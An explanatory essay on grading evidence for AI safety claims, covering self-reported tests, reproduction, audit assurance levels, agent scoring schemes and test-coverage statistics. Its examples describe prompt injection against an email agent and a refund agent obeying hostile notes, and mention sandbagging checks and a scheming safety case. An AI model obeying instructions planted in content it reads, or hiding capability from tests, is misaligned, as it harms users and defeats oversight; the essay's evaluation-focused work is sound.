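# Evidence for AI safety claims: self-reported tests, independent reproduction and external verification

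## What is a safety claim, and what kinds of evidence can support it?

A safety claim is a statement that a particular AI system, in particular conditions, will not cause or permit a particular harm, or will do so no more often than a stated rate. Developers of large AI models make such claims when they release a model (for instance, that it gives no meaningful help to someone trying to build a biological weapon), and companies that sell products built on those models make them to their customers. Regulators, insurers and buyers act on these claims, but most of them cannot look inside the system. They depend on the evidence that comes with the claim, which may be the developer's own test results, tests repeated by others, reports by outside auditors, certificates, or tables that match a set of tests to a published standard. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in how much they can support,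 and people often treat one as though it were another.

A hypothetical vendor sells an email agent, a program that uses a language model to read a customer's incoming mail, draft replies, and file or forward messages on its own. Anyone can email the agent, so a stranger's message may contain instructions, such as to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address, and the agent may follow them. The vendor calls its agent "secure" and gives three reasons. It ran 400 of its own attack cases, 40 in each of ten risk categories, and none succeeded. It says the agent "covers 10 out of 10" risks on a public list. It also holds a management-system certificate.

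Suppose all three statements are true. A buyer learns from the first that the company wrote 400 attacks, ran them against some version of the agent, and counted no successes by its own scoring. This result makes a high failure rate on attacks of that kind unlikely but does not rule out a low one. The buyer does not learn how hard the attacks were, whether the engineers had already patched the agent against those same attacks, or whether the tested version had the permissions that the buyer plans to give it.

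The second statement concerns test coverage, the share of a chosen list that at least one test touches. Ten attacks, one per category, would have earned the same 10 out of 10, and a risk missing from the list cannot lower the score. The buyer learns from the third statement that a certifying body examined how the company organises its work and found that it met a named standard, which the body could have done without sending the agent any hostile emails.

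None of this evidence shows that a system is "secure", partly because the evidence is limited and partly because the word is too vague for any evidence to settle whether it applies.

### The parts of a claim

Software engineering has an exact definition to offer. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the final draft of an international standard on the vocabulary of assurance, defines a claim as a true-false statement about limits on the value of a clearly defined property, along with limits on the uncertainty that the value stays inside them, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. (NIST, the US standards agency, carries much the same wording in its online glossary, from the 2019 edition.) This is dense, but for AI systems it comes apart into five pieces:

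- The configured system: a model together with the prompts, tools, permissions, safeguards and setting in which it runs. An email agent that may forward mail and one that may only draft replies are two different systems, even if the model inside is the same.
- The harm. "Sends the contents of a mailbox to an address outside the company" is something a tester can look for. "Insecurity" is not.
- The conditions, which for an attack include the attacker's skill, knowledge of the system and number of attempts.
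- The threshold: never, or at most once in so many attempts. The standard would add how sure one must be that the true rate stays below it.
- The period, meaning the dates or versions for which the claim holds, and the changes that end it.

An incomplete safety claim may sound firmer than a complete one, but nobody can check it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists some claims that developers might make, including that the cloud services on which their AI systems run are secure. Inspectors could agree that the servers would keep out a casual thief but not a foreign intelligence service, and still be unable to say whether the claim is true, because it doesn't specify which attackers the servers must withstand.

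Or suppose the email vendor announces that its agent does not leak customer data. In June a researcher makes it leak. The vendor replies that it replaced the underlying model in May and that the researcher tested the old one. This may well be true, and the same reply may be true next time. No finding can refute a claim that names no version or period. This is a practical problem because AI products change constantly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion can be accurate on the day of an assessment and misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

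### Who ran the tests, and with whose materials

The vendor's 400 cases are *self-reported* evidence because the vendor produced and published the result, and no outsider has re-run or checked it. Self-reported evidence can be careful and correct, and the developer usually knows the system best. But the developer also has a product to sell, and a reader who has only the published number cannot tell whether the test was careful or set up to produce a favorable result.

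When outsiders repeat a test, it matters whose materials they use. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes computing research, awards badges to papers whose results others have obtained again, and its definitions carry over fairly well to AI safety. Under version 1.1 of those definitions, announced in ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is *reproduced* when an independent group obtains it with the author's artifacts, such as code, data and scripts, and *replicated* when the group obtains it with artifacts it developed entirely by itself.

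In May 2020, ACM swapped its definitions of "replicated" and "reproduced" on the recommendation of the National Information Standards Organization, which wanted computing to match other research fields. ACM did not alter older papers, so a "Results Replicated" badge on a paper from 2019 means the same as "Results Reproduced" on one from 2021. ACM's archived page of the old version, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), also puts the label for a different experimental setup above a definition that requires the same procedure and the same measuring system. Because the two words are used inconsistently, a safety report that describes a result as "replicated" should also state who wrote the tests.

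In the email agent example, a consultant who runs the vendor's 400 cases with its scoring script and also counts zero successes has reproduced the result. That makes a miscount or an invented figure unlikely, but it wouldn't reveal a fault in the shared script or attacks the vendor didn't think of. If the consultant instead writes 400 attacks of her own, scores them her own way, and sees none succeed, she has replicated the result. This doesn't quite fit ACM's definition, because nobody outside the company can rebuild the agent from scratch. For commercial AI systems, the outsiders' "own materials" are normally the tests and the scoring, and both teams work on the developer's system.

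The two counts need not match exactly. ACM asks for agreement within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, and for differences that don't change the main claims. How much difference is tolerable therefore depends on how the claim is worded. If the consultant gets 3 successes in 400, the result is consistent with "fewer than 2% of these attacks succeed" but contradicts "no attack succeeds".

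Evidence is *externally verified* when an outside party has checked it with enough access to judge whether the claim itself holds, not only whether a result can be reproduced. For the email agent, this would mean seeing which configuration customers actually run, which cases the vendor dropped from its test suite, and what the engineers changed after earlier failures. Hardly any of this is visible from outside. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2026 that public information about AI systems rarely has enough detail to establish the precise conditions of an evaluation or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings.

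### Source, recurrence and relevance

A phrase like "independently validated" conflates three questions: who produced the evidence, whether repeating the test gives the same result, and whether that result is relevant to the claim. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others.

An outside laboratory might spend an afternoon attacking the email agent and report that no attack succeeded. The laboratory has no stake in the sale, so it is a suitable source. But language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a hostile email that fails once can succeed when it is sent again. If a second laboratory sent the same messages and two of them succeeded, the first result would be independent but not reproduced.

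A result can also be reproducible without supporting the claim it is cited for. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), uses GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions, as its main example. Anyone with the questions and access to a model can obtain roughly the same score again. Companies and commentators then cite such scores as evidence of general "reasoning", a much broader ability than answering these questions. Stanford HAI faults this interpretation rather than the benchmark, and proposes asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

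The brief also distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which can't. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion and intelligence is a construct, so a good arithmetic score supports using a model as a calculator but provides very little evidence that it is intelligent. "Secure" is also a construct. The rate at which the agent forwards mail on a stranger's instructions is a criterion, and the vendor has measured something close to it, using 400 instructions it chose itself.

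Stanford HAI's brief concentrates on claims about what models can do. With safety claims, developers usually want a low score, so they are tempted to push the number down rather than up. A capability test makes a model look better than it is if the questions are too easy, and a test of resistance to attack does the same if the attackers are too weak. Weak attackers are harder to notice from the published result, because the test can report zero successful attacks whether the model is robust or the attackers were weak.

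The third question can also have a good answer when the first has a poor one. Suppose the vendor tests the exact configuration and permissions the buyer will use, for the harm the buyer is worried about. That evidence is directly relevant to the claim, but it is self-reported, so the buyer has only the vendor's word for it.

An argument connects a result to a claim, and the email vendor has left its argument out. ISO/IEC/IEEE use "assurance argument" for the reasoning that links evidence and assumptions to a claim. They distinguish between a valid argument, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, and a sound one, which is valid and also has true premises. The vendor could make its argument that the agent is secure valid by adding the premise that an agent which withstands these 400 attacks will withstand every attack it meets in use. Nobody has given the buyer a reason to believe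 that premise, but writing it down helps the buyer see what to ask, such as how many of the attacks were in languages other than English and whether anyone outside the company tried to write another attack.

### Testing, evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

Reports on AI safety use several words for checking, sometimes interchangeably. Testing, the narrowest term, means running a system on chosen inputs and recording what it does. Evaluation is a broader term, which Brundage and colleagues (2026) apply to any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. They reserve "verification" for confirming whether one specific claim is true. Neither testing nor evaluation implies that an outsider is involved, and most companies evaluate their own models.

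An audit covers an organisation as well as its product. A qualified party systematically examines the organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish that its stated information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards. The auditor may run tests, read board minutes, interview staff and compare training logs with what the company has published. Audits are this broad partly to avoid what the 2026 paper calls an abstraction error, which is examining one component by itself and drawing a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model that refuses hostile instructions in a laboratory chat window can be part of an email agent that obeys them.

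Certification is a form of conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. The thing assessed can be a product, process, person, organisation or claim, so a reader of any certificate needs to know what the certifying body examined and which requirements it applied. The email vendor's certificate covers the company's management system, but the agent itself has no certificate.

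Testing, auditing and certification are meant to supply assurance, which ISO/IEC/IEEE define as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. They add that assurance is always about a claim. A test log, audit report or certificate can support only the claims it addresses, however thorough the work behind it. Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, known as the "expectations gap", in which the public takes an audit as a guarantee against fraud although the auditor's mandate is more limited. A buyer who takes "audited" or "certified" to mean "safe" makes the same mistake.

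### The call for checkable claims

Much of this vocabulary entered the AI debate with the 2020 report *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. It grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, and its 59 authors came from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They set out to write about trust in AI development generally, but narrowed the subject to verifiable claims to stay within what they knew. At the time, many companies were publishing ethics principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders had little means of telling whether a company followed them. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that people who board an aeroplane trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around the manufacturer, rather than its publicity about safety.

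"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" asked developers for falsifiable statements whose likelihood could be judged from evidence and argument. It borrowed a format for presenting them (claims, arguments, evidence) from the safety engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants. Its ten recommendations covered institutions, software and hardware. The first was a task force to work out how to conduct and pay for third-party audits, as an alternative to companies assessing themselves. The paper also said that checkable claims would not be enough, because some important claims cannot be verified and governments and standards bodies would still have to bring developers' incentives into line with the public interest.

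OpenAI, where Brundage and several of his co-authors then worked, announced that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms. Nearly six years later, Brundage was the lead author of the 2026 paper on auditing, with a largely different group. The situation described in that paper is still some way from what the first report recommended. Most third-party assessments of AI systems rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

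## How is the strength of evidence graded?

Several groups have published scales for judging how much to trust safety evidence, such as how much more an outside audit of an email agent should count than a vendor's own tests. The scales all have numbered levels that run upwards from zero or one, but they rank different things. One grades a whole audit, another grades the evidence for a single safeguard, and a third grades the independence of whoever produced the evidence. The same test can therefore score high on one scale and low on another.

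### Two older models

Since the 1990s, security engineers have graded how thoroughly a product is examined. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards, has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. In the version that DIN, the German standards body, publishes, EAL1 means "functionally tested", EAL2 "structurally tested", EAL3 "methodically tested and checked" and EAL4 "methodically designed, tested and reviewed". EAL5 and EAL6 add semi-formal methods, in which engineers describe the design in a restricted notation with fixed meanings. EAL7 requires formal, mathematical verification of the design.

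The names of the seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) describe the work people did on a product, not how secure it is. The catalogue entry for the newest edition, iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026), says that the levels reflect increasing rigour. Each product has its own list of security functions, and the EAL tells the buyer how thoroughly the evaluators checked whether the product performs them. TechTarget's *Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL)* explains that the assurance requirements are the same for every product, while the functional requirements differ.

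One email gateway might earn EAL5 for claiming only that nobody can log in without a password. Another might earn EAL2 for claiming that it also withstands an attacker who is already inside the company's network. The first certificate gives more confidence in a smaller claim, so its higher level doesn't help a buyer who is worried about attackers inside the network.

In medicine, panels that write treatment guidelines use a system called GRADE, which rates the evidence about each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers watch patients without assigning treatments, starts at low. Reviewers then adjust the grade for stated reasons. They lower it if the studies were badly run, disagree with each other, concern different patients or outcomes from those in question,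 are too small to give a precise answer, or appear to be a favourable selection from a larger set. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have made the effect look smaller.

A badly run trial can therefore be graded below a good observational study, and anyone who disagrees with the grade can see which step to dispute. GRADE rates evidence about the effects of treatments, so it would need to be adapted for AI. The email vendor's test with 400 attacks shows roughly how that might work. Self-reported tests would start with a low grade. A reviewer would lower it further if the tested agent had fewer permissions than the buyer's, and again if the vendor wouldn't say how many other attack sets it had tried, though the vendor could fix both problems.

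*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a framework for matching scientific claims made with AI to their evidence, likens its scheme to evidence grading in medicine and lets each field set its own thresholds. What counts as strong evidence depends on the kind of claim. A mathematical proof that a trusted checking program accepts needs no repeat experiment, whereas the claim that a finding can support a new drug needs evidence of safety and efficacy and validation by outsiders.

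### Levels for a whole audit

In a 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The level indicates how confident the auditor is in the conclusions, so an auditor could in principle find, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance in much the same way.

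| Level | Duration | What the company opens to auditors | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
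| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; records of computing use; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year |
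| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; sites and staff at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in established cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors run private tests for dangerous capabilities, make a limited attempt to break the safeguards, and read what the company gives them. They largely take the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that the auditors found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit, but they think it adds a good deal to self-assessment.

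AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors re-run some of the company's internal evaluations. If a company publishes its own test scores next to an AAL-1 report, the reader can't assume that any outsider has reproduced them. AAL-2 auditors also attack the system more extensively, look for sandbagging (a model deliberately doing worse on a test than it could), and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. The paper's sample conclusion at this level is that the auditors reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Reproducing the scores doesn't show whether the evaluations would have exposed a dangerous capability, so for that the reader depends on the auditors' own attacks.

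AAL-3 auditors stay for years, monitor models and computing use automatically, study the models' internals, and review major decisions as the company makes them. They could conclude that no undisclosed training run has exceeded an agreed size. Someone other than the company has to pay them. Even so, a reader who believes the company would exploit any chance to deceive would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

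AAL-4 borrows methods from arms control. Several teams with no shared dependencies verify the company independently, inspectors arrive unannounced, whistleblowers can earn bounties, and engineers take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering. An audit at this level might conclude, for example, that the company has kept to agreed restrictions on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to evade them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need something like AAL-4 to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

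In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and said early pilots had taken place. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain and possible only if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

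The framework is a proposal that its authors call an early step, and they describe its cost figures as very uncertain estimates. Auditors can't yet carry out the top two levels, so nobody has been able to measure whether an AAL-3 audit catches more than an AAL-2 audit does.

Some audits may also not fit any single level. Each level sets a duration, a depth of access, a breadth of inquiry and a degree of suspicion, and all four rise together from one level to the next. An auditor who gets full access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training) for two weeks has the access of AAL-3 but the duration of AAL-1. Rating this audit AAL-1 would understate the auditor's access, and any higher rating would overstate the time the auditor had.

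### Levels for the evidence behind one safeguard

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades a single released version of an AI agent. It checks for 40 capabilities, such as preventing runs from continuing without limit and treating text from strangers as data rather than instructions. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 for how well the agent achieves it, and a separate level for the strength of the evidence behind that rating. A strong safeguard described only in the manual gets a rating of 3 with very weak evidence.

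The evidence levels carry credits, which discount the rating. The last column applies them to the email agent's defence against hostile messages.

| Level | Source of the evidence | Credit | For the email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nobody could assess it | 0.00 | The vendor shows neither documents nor code |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 | The manual says the agent ignores instructions in incoming mail |
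| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 | A reviewer finds the mechanism in the code |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 | The vendor submits logs tied to the released version, and the assessor re-runs a sample |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can re-run | 0.95 | Outsiders can repeat the attacks themselves |
| E5a | The assessor's sandbox, an isolated test environment | 1.00 | The assessor attacks the agent with messages the vendor has never seen |
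| E5b | Testing independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 | A third party with no tie to either does so |

(For three capabilities, such as publishing a way to report security problems, the code or configuration is all there is to see, and E2 earns 0.90.)

A capability with rating r and evidence credit e scores (r/3) × e. Naik and colleagues average these scores, weighted by severity (3 for high, 2 for medium, 1 for low), and express the result out of 100. The agent gets one "stripe" for every 12.5 points, up to seven.

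Because the rating is multiplied by a weight for the evidence, a strong safeguard that exists only on paper can outscore an adequate one that a reviewer has found in the code: the first earns 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, and the second earns 2/3 × 0.70, or about 0.47. Naik and colleagues know this, and report the ratings and the evidence separately beside the score. They also add gates, which are minimum requirements that apply whatever the score. An agent that falls short on any of the main safety capabilities stays at one stripe, and to rise above two it must show its safety behaviours in actual runs. E3 evidence allows at most four stripes, E4 or E5a allows at most six, and a seventh requires E5b.

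Run evidence counts only if it meets a specification. For hostile messages, the specification requires at least twenty attacks from a published suite, held back from the developer and each repeated at least five times without a single success. The email vendor's 400 attacks would not qualify, because the vendor wrote them.

Naik and colleagues tried the model on 30 public repositories of agent software, using only code and documents. Without runs of the software, no agent could get more than two stripes, so the trial could test only the bottom of the scale. Seventeen agents got one stripe and one got two. The judges could not determine a level for the other twelve because they had not seen the files they needed.

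Three language models judged each agent. They read a dossier of extracts, at most 90,000 characters long, typically taken from 11 files in a folder of more than 130. When a new panel judged the same dossiers, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. In a comparison of 22 agents where most of the dossiers changed, only 11 levels matched, which is no better than chance. The judges had changed too, but this probably explains little of the difference, because the level stayed the same in all eight cases where only the panel changed. The choice of files mattered far more than the choice of judges. A human reviewer who can read only some of the files could easily have the same problem.

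In the trial, Naik and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations that randomly varied the credits, the severity weights, the width of a stripe and the cut-offs for thin evidence. No simulation changed the final level of more than one of the 30 agents, but lowering the safety gate by one rating point changed the levels of 13. The levels in this trial therefore depended much more on the gate, a threshold chosen by judgement, than on the exact values of the credits, which are given to two decimal places.

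The model's developers call its settings uncalibrated and its levels not yet validated. They revised the rules after seeing results from the same 30 repositories, used judges from a single model family, and did not compare any of the ratings with those of human experts. A computer check confirmed that 99% of the passages the first panel quoted exist in the cited files, but no one has measured whether the passages support the ratings. The developers advise against using a level to approve an agent for deployment, certify it or rank it publicly.

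### Separate ratings for the tester, the safeguard and the claim

Srivastava's (2026) method in *R-BED*, short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, uses separate scales for the independence of the evidence, the assurance of each safeguard, and the standing of each claim. It does not combine them into an overall score.

The scale grades independence from I0 to I3, according to who assessed the system. At I0, the assessor is the team that builds or operates the system. At I1, it is a separate team within the same reporting line, and at I2, it is an independent function inside the organisation with its own reporting line. I3 requires an external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. An external consultant who hopes that the email vendor will hire her again doesn't clearly meet this last condition, and no other level covers her.

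Safeguards have levels L0 to L3. At L0, the safeguard exists and is on record. At L1, someone has reviewed its design and found no way for the model to get around it. At L2, measurements taken under stated attack conditions also meet thresholds fixed in advance. At L3, an I2 or I3 party has also verified those measurements. A safeguard measured only by its own team can reach L2 at most.

Every important claim then has one of four statuses:

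- Supported: adequate evidence backs the claim, but only for the versions, conditions and period that the evidence covers.
- Refuted: the evidence shows that the system violated a required condition.
- Unresolved: something crucial is missing or too uncertain. Srivastava insists that this does not mean safe.
- Not applicable: a documented reason explains why the claim does not arise.

Srivastava's worked example is an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. One claim is that a check on the company's server stops refunds over a limit, whatever the model requests. The team that built the agent forces 25 over-limit attempts, and none goes through. Srivastava marks the claim unresolved because 25 attempts are too few to show a failure rate below the 10% threshold set beforehand, and because nobody has tested how fast staff would notice a failure. The company then adds an independent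 authorisation service, and a reviewer from outside the team forces 60 attempts. Again none goes through, and this time the claim is marked supported. A report that gave only the number of failures, which was zero in both tests, would have hidden the difference between them.

Another claim is that a hostile note in the text the agent reads cannot override the refund policy. This claim is refuted, because 3 of 20 such notes led the agent to request an over-limit refund. A third claim, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed, is unresolved because there isn't enough data from realistic operation. Under Srivastava's rules, this blocks full deployment, and the company may run only a pilot on 5% of tickets for 30 days.

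On these scales, the email vendor's 400 attacks are I0 evidence. They could bring a safeguard to L2 only if someone had reviewed its design and the vendor had set a threshold before testing. The claim "secure" remains unresolved because it has no threshold.

Srivastava says that nobody has validated any of this empirically, and that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system. He lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that reviewers would agree on the statuses more often than chance and that independent testers find failures that self-assessment misses. Most people who rank evidence by independence take the latter for granted, and he is right to treat it as a hypothesis.

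### One ladder or several ratings?

The best reason for a single ladder is that people can use it. A purchasing officer can write "AAL-2 or higher" into a contract more easily than a page of separate ratings. A single level also gives developers a target and makes it harder for them to advertise only their most flattering rating. The email vendor has already done something similar with its clean test, full coverage and certificate.

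*The Gold in Bias* (2026) argues that the field has many ways to verify AI systems but, unlike other high-stakes fields, no framework for classifying the strength of the evidence they produce. In what it calls a first attempt, the paper proposes two hierarchies. The first grades internal validity, roughly whether a test shows what it appears to show about the system tested. The second grades external validity, or how far the result carries over to other settings. The paper places evidence for traditional AI systems around level 3 on the internal scale and level 2 on the external one, and often finds the reverse for generative AI. Neither kind of system is ahead overall, so combining the scales into a single ranking would require deciding which counts for more.

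Independence raises the same difficulty, because a careful test by the developer can be stronger evidence than a careless one by an outsider. In *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, Creadore and Woakz (2026) audited Praxa, an AI agent, from inside the project. An earlier report on 139 test cases had recorded zero failures at the "gate" that decides whether development may proceed. They found that 27 of the cases had failed, but the gate did not count them because the team had listed them as known gaps. They also found that a reported 94% reduction in the text fed to the model fell to 47% once they counted the step that produced it. Their audit would probably rate I0 on Srivastava's scale. An outsider who only re-ran the gate would presumably have recorded the same zero failures but received a better independence rating.

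The strength of a clean result depends on how much likelier it is if the agent is robust than if it is vulnerable, so a vendor's own test can be stronger evidence than an outside laboratory's. Suppose the vendor runs a demanding test that a robust agent passes 95% of the time and a vulnerable one 10% of the time. A clean result is then 9.5 times as likely from a robust agent. Suppose the outside laboratory runs an easy test that a robust agent also passes 95% of the time, but a vulnerable one passes 80% of the time. Its clean result is only about 1.2 times as likely from a robust agent, which gives the buyer almost no evidence of robustness.

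Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the vendor would publish a clean result even after a bad one. A vulnerable agent then gets a clean report 37% of the time, and the vendor's ratio drops from 9.5 to about 2.6. Even after this heavy discount for self-reporting, the vendor's test is still the stronger evidence. With these figures, the outside test becomes stronger only when the chance of a false clean report exceeds about 80%. A ladder that always ranks outside tests first will therefore get the order wrong in some cases, as will one that ignores independence.

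I made these figures up to show the structure of the problem, and real ones would be hard to come by.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers outside Google DeepMind examined the company's argument that its models cannot yet scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while evading oversight. Two of the reviewers asked whether each body of evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They valued having to look at the evidence from different angles, but the outputs were "not directly useful" because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use, and more exact arithmetic wouldn't have settled either.

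A further objection is that some kinds of evidence have no order at all, because they answer different questions. Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, sort the evidence for privacy claims into six classes, which they call "complementary rather than ordered":

- Policies and agreements establish what disclosure the partners have authorised.
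- Formal proofs establish a property under stated assumptions.
- Configuration records and attestations establish which code and settings were active.
- Attacks and benchmarks show resistance to the attacks that someone tried.
- Operating records show whether the assumptions continued to hold.
- Provenance records tie the evidence to a particular version.

A proof does not always rank above other kinds of evidence. A proof that a protocol keeps a hospital's data secret is of little use if the hospital runs a different version of the protocol, and only a configuration record can show which version it runs. But that record can confirm that certain code ran without showing that the code enforced the right policy. Kotevska and colleagues therefore want reviewers to note the relevance, coverage and strength of each piece of evidence, and not to merge these into one score. They illustrate this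 with a worked scenario and leave validation in real deployments to later work.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) takes a similar position on AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. A robot may still hit things even if its model predicts well, and a robot that completes a task safely once may not stay safe over months of use. The paper treats these levels of evidence as complementary, and separately classifies each study by how directly it bears on the claim.

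Different scales use the same label for different things, so a vendor could quote a grade truthfully and still mislead a buyer who compares scales. "E1" means the most direct kind of evidence in *Towards Safe World Models* but only documentation in *AgentStripes*. "I3" means an external party in Srivastava's scale and a grade of internal validity in *The Gold in Bias*.

The arguments for separate ratings seem stronger where someone has to judge the evidence, but buyers still need a short answer. Srivastava's method keeps the ratings separate, then uses fixed rules to turn them into one of five decisions: deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate or stop. Naik and colleagues keep a headline level but require assessors to publish it with its range, the mix of evidence behind it and the type of party that did the assessment.

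If a single level is needed, basing it on the weakest essential part is safer than taking an average. The gates in *AgentStripes* work this way. With an average, the email vendor could use excellent documentation to make up for a missing defence against hostile messages, instead of having to build the defence and show that it works.

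## What does a passed test suite allow one to conclude?

Safety grades are often based on a clean pass, such as the email vendor's test in which all 400 attacks failed. A clean pass supports conclusions about how much the tests covered and, with some statistics, how often the agent could still be failing. Buyers easily overestimate how much it shows about either.

### Coverage of what?

Test coverage is the share of a list that has been tested, so the meaning of "full coverage" depends on what the list contains. Programmers usually measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that at least one test runs. Requirement coverage is the share of written requirements that have a test, and risk-category coverage, which the email vendor quotes, is the share of listed risks that have one. Input-space coverage would be the share of all possible inputs tested, but nobody can list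 every possible email. A 20-word message drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary can take 10⁸⁰ forms. Testers therefore sort inputs into groups, such as short and long messages or English and other languages, and count how many they have tested. The choice of groups determines how hard it is to reach 100%.

Code coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests run. The lines to be covered come from the program itself, so a vendor can't shorten the list to improve the score. But coverage can't reveal a missing safeguard, because a safeguard that nobody wrote has no lines to cover. Coverage is also nearly useless for a language model, because processing one harmless email runs almost all of the code that operates the model. The model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights and hardly at all on which lines run.

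Software engineers have long argued about whether higher code coverage means better tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five open-source Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They randomly drew 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on from the tests each program's developers had written, for a total of 31,000 suites. To measure how well a suite finds faults, they used a tool to put small errors into a program, such as a reversed condition or a deleted call, and calculated the share of altered versions the suite caught.

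When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the suites, coverage and fault detection rose together. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.79 and 0.95 for the five programs. But larger suites tend to cover more code and catch more faults. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was always lower. For a library that handles dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For one that handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suites. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one similar to what US aviation rules require for the most critical software, were no more informative than counting lines. They concluded that low coverage can reveal under-tested parts of a program, but high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective.

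Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). Chen and colleagues object that nobody sets out to write exactly 100 tests, and that size and coverage are so closely linked that holding one fixed is bound to weaken the other's correlation with fault detection. In their experiment on 231 real faults, suites built by adding only tests that increased coverage caught more faults than random suites of the same size. But when they started from tests that caught a fault and cut them down to a smaller set with full coverage, the chance of catching the fault dropped substantially.

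These results are compatible if coverage helps testers choose which test to write next but is a poor measure of a finished suite. The email vendor was right to write attacks in all ten categories, but covering them all doesn't show whether those attacks could expose a weakness. The vendor could check by introducing a deliberate fault, in this case switching off the agent's defences, and rerunning the same 400 attacks. If every attack still fails, the attacks are too weak to show that the defences work.

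Srivastava recommends this kind of comparison, with an allowance for chance. In his invented example, 12 of 40 failures cause harm with a safeguard off, and 1 of 80 causes harm with it on. The observed rate falls from 30% to 1.25%, a 96% reduction. He then compares the highest plausible rate with the safeguard on to the lowest plausible rate with it off. By this more cautious comparison, up to 41% of the original rate could remain, so the data support a claim of only at least a 59% reduction.

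### How much zero failures rules out

Suppose the email agent obeys 1% of hostile emails, and each of the 400 tests is an independent draw from those emails. The agent withstands a single attack with probability 0.99, and all 400 with probability 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so a clean result would be surprising. If the agent obeys only 0.1% of hostile emails, it passes all 400 tests about 67% of the time.

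More generally, a system with failure rate p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which this probability is exactly 5%, because any higher rate would produce a clean result less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

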